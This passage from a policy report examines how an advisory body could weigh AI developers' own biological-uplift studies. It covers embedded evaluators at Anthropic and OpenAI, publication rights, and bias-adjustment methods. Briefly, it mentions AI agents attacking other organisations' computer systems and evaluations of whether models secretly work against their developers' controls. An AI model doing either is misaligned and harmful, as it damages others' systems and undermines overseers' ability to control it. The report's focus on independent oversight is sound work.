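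SecureBio charges some companies for the cost of testing and does other assessments for free, and it discloses in each report which applies. It refuses any payment that depends on the results. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, which makes it harder for the company to quote a finding out of context.

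These terms deal with most of the ways a developer could influence a particular assessment. They do little to protect the next assessment from the developer's influence, because a company that dislikes a report can hire a different assessor. They also apply only when a developer agrees to an assessment, and some important decisions are made without one. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment based on non-public information about the model's chemical and biological risks. It recommended letting a third party see all the data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions.

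### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month that included a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators. The pledges followed incidents that summer in which AI agents attacked other organisations' computer systems, so biology was not the main concern.

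Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, so even the outsiders with the best access may be unable to check what Anthropic reports about its customers' biological research.

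Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published. Anthropic's final terms with METR are fairly generous. The company can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. The evaluators can examine some of OpenAI's unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, roughly whether models do what their developers intend and whether the company would notice if they didn't. None of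 the four organisations is assigned to check OpenAI's uplift studies.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risk assessments | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
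| Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Anthropic | Model tests and attempts to defeat safeguards | Early stage, with fewer publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company's controls | Apollo, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Goodfire will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

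Anthropic's arrangement with SecureBio is the most important one for the Mechanism, but it has some of the weakest publication rights. Reuters reported that Anthropic has three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Under SecureBio's published principles, developers can't suppress unfavourable results, but a company whose approval is required for publication could hold back the whole review. SecureBio has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current one.

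*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

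Suppose a biological review had the same terms, and an employee mentioned that the company had run five uplift studies and published one. The evaluator would have to find records of the other four or persuade the company to confirm that they existed. If the company refused, the evaluator could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but perhaps not that four studies were unpublished.

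Evaluators may also have trouble finding that employee. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought, with good reason, that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

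Few results have appeared. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes a six-week project, and Apollo's project will last longer, so neither is likely to finish before the treaty's Working Group meets in December.

METR's assessment of Anthropic best shows what deeper access can add. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a biological risk report could similarly describe a model as below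 a threshold without revealing how close it was. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence.

### Who should design the tests, and who should pay?

Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation. These include the expertise, money, model access and classified information the evaluation requires, how urgent it is, and how easily someone else could verify it. They would first identify who can do the work, then choose among those candidates by speed and independence. If the most capable candidate is a company with a conflict of interest, the choice depends partly on whether a public body could detect a faulty test.

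By these criteria, government institutes should themselves develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced weapons, because that work may require classified information and deep access to the model. For uplift studies that use unclassified information, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

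The reasons given for having outsiders run uplift studies are too optimistic. They depend on such studies being fairly cheap and not needing extensive model access unless the model is open-weight. Large laboratory trials are expensive, although written studies can be cheap, and a study limited to the product on sale will miss any capabilities that the safeguards block. The recommendation is still sound if there is enough funding and the developer supplies a helpful-only model.

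The main objection to outside evaluators is that an organisation that needs regular work from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy. In the clearest case, Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. After the Enron scandal, US law similarly barred accountants from selling many consulting services to companies they audit.

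Evaluators who take no money from a developer still depend on it for access, and an organisation known for its inside access could lose much of its influence if the developer stopped letting it in. METR's experience is some evidence that criticism doesn't lead to this, because METR had criticised Anthropic's support for an earlier safety claim and later received the best access of any evaluator. But Anthropic had little at stake in that argument, and nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator whose finding threatened to block an important release.

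Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund like the one Righetti suggested. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founders together and make the first payment. Because the Forum represents the developers, someone else would need to choose the evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, which would also let governments see the contracts. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to preregister some internal safety tests, similar to Europe's notification rule for pesticide studies.

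A legal audit duty, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, goes further than the September pledges because a developer can't withdraw from it at will. Its value for assessing biological risk would depend on whether the auditor can examine the uplift studies, including unpublished ones, or can only confirm that the company followed its own safety policy. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has much the same reason to please the developer as an invited evaluator does.

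## Ways to weight a developer's study

Embedded evaluators and audit laws may eventually give the Advisory Mechanism better evidence, but its members would still have to weigh studies that nobody outside the company has checked. They could exclude every developer-run study, discount each one by a fixed amount, judge it by its design alone, or give it more weight if it meets certain conditions. To choose between these policies, they need to know how a company's stake in the results affects how those results should be interpreted.

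### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A committee thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives material uplift, meaning enough to justify stronger safeguards. If the model does give material uplift, a study would detect it 70% of the time. If there were no material uplift, the study would still report it 5% of the time.

Suppose an honest researcher runs the study and gets a null result. That would happen 30% of the time if there were material uplift and 95% of the time if there weren't. Since the committee started at even odds, the null result lowers the chance of material uplift from 50% to 30/(30 + 95), or 24%. A positive result would have raised it from 50% to 70/(70 + 5), or 93%.

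Suppose a developer that hopes for a null result runs the same study and finds a way to present 40% of positive results as null, perhaps by changing the main outcome. It would then report a null 58% of the time if the uplift were real (30% plus 40% of 70%) and 97% of the time if it weren't. A reported null would lower the committee's estimate only to 37%. A reported positive would still raise it to 93%, because the developer never invents positives and hides true and false ones at the same rate.

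The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a reported result is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that there is no material uplift, an honest null result has a ratio of about 3.2 and the developer's null result about 1.7. For the claim that there is material uplift, a positive result has a ratio of 14 in both cases.

A developer that wants to advertise a powerful model has the opposite effect. If it presents 20% of null results as positive, a positive result raises the estimate only to 76%, while a null result still lowers it to 24%. If a committee can't tell which kind of developer ran the study and thinks the two are equally likely, its estimate should be 81% after a positive result and 32% after a null.

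Access matters as well as honesty. Suppose an honest outside team can test only the version on sale and would detect real uplift just 40% of the time. A null result from that team would lower a 50% probability of real uplift to 39%, about as small a drop as the distorted developer study produces. The developer's null result would be more informative than the outside team's unless the company hid more than about 45% of its positive results.

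Finally, a developer might run three honest studies and publish one null result if it gets any. The chance of at least one null is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, if the uplift is real, and almost 100% if it isn't. The published null should therefore lower the estimate only to 40%, but a committee that didn't know about the other two studies would lower it to 24%. If those two studies were positive and the committee could see all three, its estimate would be 98%.

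| Invented study | Chance of material uplift after a null | After a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with full access | 24% | 93% |
| Developer presents 40% of positives as null | 37% | 93% |
| Developer presents 20% of nulls as positive | 24% | 76% |
| Honest outside team with limited access | 39% | 89% |
| Developer runs three studies and shows a null if it has one | 40% | Over 99% |

Preregistration makes both kinds of distortion harder. If a developer names its main outcome and analysis in advance, readers can see whether it changed them to turn a positive result into a null one. If it registers every study, the committee also knows how many results to expect and can suspect that any missing ones were unwelcome. In the example, preregistration would allow a null result to lower the estimate to 24% instead of 37% or 40%, without any change to the experiment. But it can't reveal a study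 that the company never registered.

### Excluding or discounting every study

Excluding all developer-run studies has advantages. The rule is easy to apply, no company can lobby for special treatment, and nobody has to estimate how biased a study is. Governments would also have less reason to suspect that companies had shaped the committee's conclusions. Another benefit is that a developer that wanted the committee to consider results on its model would have to let someone else run the experiment.

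But excluding developers' studies discards their warnings as well as their reassurances. A committee that ignored a positive result from a developer hoping for a null result would stay at 50% when it should have moved to 93%. A company could also exploit the rule by running the most worrying tests itself, since the committee would then have to ignore the results. Journals that refuse tobacco companies' research lose little because outsiders can study smokers without the companies, whereas few outsiders can test a helpful-only model.

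A fixed discount would keep the studies but reduce the influence of each by the same amount. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a precedent in which researchers corrected observational studies of medical treatments because separate evidence showed that the median study overestimated the effect by 30%. Such a discount is transparent and treats all companies alike, and states could agree on it before anyone knew which company it would hurt.

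Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much sponsorship affects the results of uplift studies. Even in medicine, careful estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to about half, so a discount borrowed from drug trials would be falsely precise.

A fixed discount also works badly when the direction of bias is known. Suppose the committee halves the effect of every developer's result. A null result then lowers its estimate from 50% to 37%, which is correct for the company that hides 40% of its positive results. But a positive result from the same company raises the estimate only to 72%, instead of 93%, so the committee would be discounting warnings it had good reason to believe. It would also apply the same discount to a developer that had registered its plan and given its data to outsiders, which would leave other developers little reason to take those steps.

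### Bero and Sterne on funding

The committee could instead ignore who ran a study and judge only how well they ran it. Cochrane's standard tool for assessing drug trials rates features such as randomisation and blinding as a low, unclear or high risk of bias. In 2013, Cochrane's researchers debated a similar choice when they argued about whether to add the source of funding to the tool.

Bero, who co-wrote Cochrane's review of sponsorship, thought Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool should include an item for funding. She argued that funding fits the definition of a bias, that there is evidence it affects results, and that the tool's existing items don't capture that effect. She didn't mind if funding overlapped with other items, because sources of bias need not be mutually exclusive. She thought her opponents assumed that reviewers could identify and perfectly measure every way a trial goes wrong.

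Sterne (2013) argued the opposing case at a symposium in Quebec City, in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*. He agreed that conflicts of interest were a huge problem. But he said drug companies tend to employ skilled people who follow detailed procedures, and he saw little evidence that their methods were worse or that they committed fraud more often. He attributed the bias mainly to poorly chosen comparators, missing outcomes and unpublished studies.

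Sterne therefore thought that a funding item would wrongly blame individual trials. He saw little sense, for example, in calling the published trials of the flu drug Tamiflu biased when the real problem was that a meta-analysis of them almost certainly left out negative trials. He wanted reviewers to assess missing evidence for the whole set of studies.

His other main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In 2000, researchers published a Merck-sponsored trial in which heart attacks were five times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). They suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne argued that the danger had been visible in published results for years. A reviewer who had discarded the trial because Merck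 paid for it would have lost some of the best evidence against the drug.

His alternative was to display conflicts of interest prominently in every review. When a company had supplied most of the evidence, reviewers would check its comparators closely and search especially hard for missing results. This is good advice for drug trials, because reviewers can search public registries and ask regulators for their files. The Mechanism would usually have no such sources for uplift studies. If it judged each study by its design and then searched for missing ones without finding any, it could easily treat an incomplete record as complete.

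Bero's position therefore suits uplift studies better, and the 2017 update of the Cochrane review supports her claim that the usual ratings miss some bias. However, the source of funding is a crude guide to bias, and a committee mainly needs to know who controlled the study.

Lundh (2018) reported that 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews had included funding or conflicts of interest in their bias ratings, even though the rating tool had no item for them. In 2015, Cochrane's methods group decided to develop a separate tool, the *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials*, which distinguishes a cause for "concern" from a risk of "bias". Reviewers decide whether a trial's funders or main researchers raise notable concern, and whether they have enough information to judge. They can then compare the results with and without the trials that raise notable concern. With this approach, the Mechanism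 could say that a study was well designed and still report doubts about the company's role.

### Adjusting for each bias separately

A committee that notes a concern about a study still has to decide how far to move its estimate. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) propose a way to work this out without repeating any experiments. Their example is an injection that helps prevent some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. A British appraisal had found 11 relevant studies, most of them poor, and based its conclusions mainly on two. Turner and colleagues used eight, only one of which was a randomised trial.

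They first wrote down the exact question, then described an ideal version of each study, without its flaws. Differences between the real study and its ideal version are internal biases. One study had this kind of bias because it compared treated women with women from earlier years. Differences between the ideal version and the original question, such as a different dose, are external biases. An uplift study has external bias if it tests students on a harmless task when the committee wants to know about attackers and a dangerous one.

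Four assessors then estimated each bias separately. They gave a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as not. For biases that simply add to or subtract from the result, the main calculation is short:

adjusted result = reported result − expected bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

The experiment with 100 students found an uplift of one point, with a standard error of 0.4. If assessors think the developer's choices lowered the result by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the adjusted uplift is 1.2 points and its standard error is 0.5, the square root of 0.4² + 0.3². The 95% interval widens from 0.2–1.8 to 0.2–2.2. After the adjustment, the best estimate is slightly more worrying, but the committee is less sure of it.

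Turner and colleagues' own adjustment had a similar effect. The combined odds ratio moved only from 0.28 to 0.25, but the variance of the estimate almost tripled. The 95% interval widened from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56, which was still strong evidence that the injection worked. The largest study lost the most influence, because a large sample reduces chance error but not bias.

Running many studies doesn't solve this problem if they share a bias. Welton, Ades and colleagues derived limits on how much information studies at high risk of bias can provide in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* (2009). If all of a developer's studies had the same unknown bias, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, even a hundred of them couldn't bring the standard error below 0.3. An outside study with a different bias might help more than another ten from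 the developer.

Turner and colleagues reject the common shortcut of weighting studies by a quality score, because many items on such scales may be unrelated to bias and giving a study less weight doesn't correct a result that is too low. But their method doesn't cover unpublished studies or selectively reported outcomes. They say reviewers should deal with those before estimating anything else, and for developers' studies that is likely to be the hardest part.

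Basing the estimates on more than opinion would also help. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) combined assessors' judgements with evidence from 64 earlier meta-analyses. It cites research suggesting that weak randomisation or a lack of blinding exaggerates effects by about 10% on average. No similar collection of uplift studies exists yet, so the Mechanism's assessors would have to rely mostly on their own judgement and should give wide ranges.

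### A procedure without a laboratory

The remaining policy is to accept developers' studies on certain conditions. It takes more work than the others and depends on assessors' judgement, which companies and governments will dispute. It also depends partly on answers from developers that the committee can't verify. But it keeps alarming results in the review, gives less weight to reassurance that nobody can check, and gives developers a reason to improve their studies. For a body that can't run its own experiments, it is the best of the four policies.

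A temporary working group could do this with four or five assessors, the number Turner and colleagues recommend. They also recommend that stakeholders approve the assessors in advance when a decision is politically sensitive. For this review, states should approve them before anyone knows which studies are under review, and no assessor should have a stake in a developer. Turner and colleagues found that each study took an assessor about two hours, and that one person needed at least three more hours to complete the checklist. Ten studies would therefore take each assessor about 20 hours, which a working group could manage but the Reporting Committee could not in its six days a year.

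The assessors should judge each study before they see its results. Rhodes and colleagues gave their 12 assessors a summary of each trial's methods and withheld the published papers, so that the results wouldn't influence their opinions. One member of the working group could prepare similar summaries, which would work for many studies but not for famous ones.

For each study, the working group should try to answer these questions.

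| Question | What raises the study's weight | What to do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What claim does it test? | A stated model version, user, task and size of uplift that would matter | Limit the finding to the conditions described |
| Who controlled it? | Outsiders who controlled the analysis and had a written right to publish | Assume that the developer was in control |
| What did the developer stand to gain? | A result that was costly to the developer | Allow for bias in either direction |
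| How many studies did the developer start? | A public record of every study and its main outcome | Assume that there may be others |
| Could it have detected material uplift? | Enough participants, thorough elicitation, a suitable comparison group and a scale with room for a high score | Give a null result little weight |
| Who has checked it? | A public statement from an outside body that saw the full data | Rely only on what readers can check |

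Some of this information should be easy to supply. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that system cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week. Another warned that finding no uplift in one misuse scenario doesn't rule out uplift in scenarios nobody studied. A third thought contracts could protect researchers' right to publish, though Paskov and colleagues note that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power.

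The assessors should then record two weights for each study, one to apply if the result is null and another if it is positive. A small study by a company that hopes to find low risk might get almost no weight if the result is null and much more if it is positive. If the assessors set both weights before seeing the result, they can't adjust them to suit it.

Once the group has combined the results, it should repeat the analysis without any developer-run studies and publish both figures. In the invented example, the null result from the developer's distorted study and the outside team's null result together lower the estimated chance of material uplift from 50% to 27%, assuming that their errors are independent. Without the developer's study, the figure is 39%. The 39% figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the outside team had worse access, but governments can see from the difference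 how much the estimate depends on trusting the company.

The assessors may still disagree. Turner and colleagues would rather show each assessor's analysis separately than hide a real disagreement in an average. The Mechanism could do the same if its final rules allow minority views.

The committee should also keep its estimate of the risk separate from its advice on what to do about it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that wrongly ruling out a biological danger does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose it does ten times as much harm. Precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of material uplift is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Even the honest null result in the example leaves that chance at 24%, so governments could accept the study completely and still keep the safeguards.

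### Two trials under the procedure

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 supports two claims, which should get different weights. People with the model scored 63% on their plans, compared with 25% for those without it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, even with such small groups, and the company adopted stricter safeguards partly because of the result. The committee should therefore give considerable weight to the claim that the model helps people write better plans, though somewhat less than if an outside team had run the trial, because a developer can also use an alarming result as advertising.

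Anthropic also claims that the uplift fell below its threshold. This claim deserves very little weight, because the company set the threshold itself and the trial was too small to establish whether the uplift was below it. Before giving the claim more weight, the committee would want to know whether Anthropic had run other trials of the same model and whether it chose the scoring method in advance.

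The Active Site laboratory trial does better on most of the questions. Its researchers registered the main outcome, and the developers who helped pay for it didn't control publication. SecureBio considers it the only uplift study so far that is large enough. But it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it resembles the outside team in the invented example. If the committee started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the models had doubled those odds, the null result would lower its estimate to about 40%. The result is strong evidence against a fivefold increase in the success rate, because the 95% interval ends at 2.62.

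Neither trial tested a 2026 model. SecureBio suggests identifying what helped or misled participants in a large trial, then finding cheap benchmark tests that track the same abilities in newer models. If the scores predicted uplift, a committee could update its estimate between trials. SecureBio admits that the link between test scores and real harm is poorly understood, so any such update should be modest for now.

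Removing Anthropic's trial would make little difference to the general finding that models help with work done on paper or a computer, because an outside study of computer-based biology problems also found a large effect. The claim about the threshold would have no support left. The committee's report could say:

> Language models available in mid-2025 substantially improved novices' performance on written and computer-based biology tasks. This finding does not depend on developers' own studies. An independent trial found no clear improvement in laboratory work, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. The claim that Claude Opus 4 fell below its developer's threshold depends on one small trial that the developer designed, so we give the claim little weight. We cannot apply these results to later models without further evidence.

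### Objections

If the committee discounts developers' studies, it might discourage developers from publishing them. Much of this research is voluntary, and a company that expects suspicion whatever it does could keep its results private. But a company with a null result would still gain by publishing it. In the example, even the distorted null result lowers the committee's estimate from 50% to 37%, and one that met the conditions would lower it to 24%. The committee should never give the same benefit to a company that doesn't publish its results.

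Companies with alarming results are a harder case. They may stay silent because the committee would believe them, and giving those results less weight would defeat the purpose of the review. Only a legal duty to disclose could do much about this silence, and the Mechanism couldn't impose one.

Some details are also too dangerous to publish. STREAM suggests that a developer could show those to a government AI institute and publish the institute's statement. The developer could still answer the committee's other questions openly. SecureBio thinks sharing details privately with auditors only partly makes up for the loss of outside scrutiny, so the committee should give a confidential study less weight than one that anyone can check.

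A developer could register a study plan while keeping it secret. It would publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document, and later show the plan to a trusted institute. Any change to the plan would change the code, so the institute could confirm that the developer hadn't altered it. The public would learn only that a study existed.

All these probabilities are guesses, but the other policies depend on guesses too. A committee that judges design alone assumes that the company never hides a positive result, while one that ignores a developer's null result assumes that the company would have reported a null whatever happened. Turner and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where reviewers discard some studies on fairly arbitrary grounds and then treat the rest as perfect.

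If the developer in the example hid 20% of its positives instead of 40%, a null would lower the estimate to 31%. If it hid 60%, the estimate after a null would be 42%. A positive would raise the estimate to 93% in every case. Committee members could therefore disagree considerably about the company's honesty and still agree that its positives deserve more weight than its nulls. Turner and colleagues' four assessors also reached similar answers, with adjusted odds ratios from 0.25 to 0.31, but they were also the paper's authors and may have agreed more than independent experts would.

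The most serious objection is that firms can learn to meet the conditions without producing useful evidence. SecureBio warns that test results become less reliable once important decisions depend on them. A developer could register every study, hire independent graders and recruit plenty of people, but choose a task that it already knows its model does badly. The study would meet most of the conditions, and its null result would be honestly reported but nearly worthless.

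The working group should give the most weight to the conditions that are hardest to exploit. A company can easily hire graders, but it gives up real control if outsiders choose the task or decide whether to publish. The group could also suggest tasks for developers' next studies and ask why a company had avoided an obvious one. Turner and colleagues' checklist includes a category for other suspected bias, which would let assessors mark down a study that satisfied every question in the table but still seemed designed to find nothing. The assessors should have to explain their suspicion in writing so that the company can answer it.
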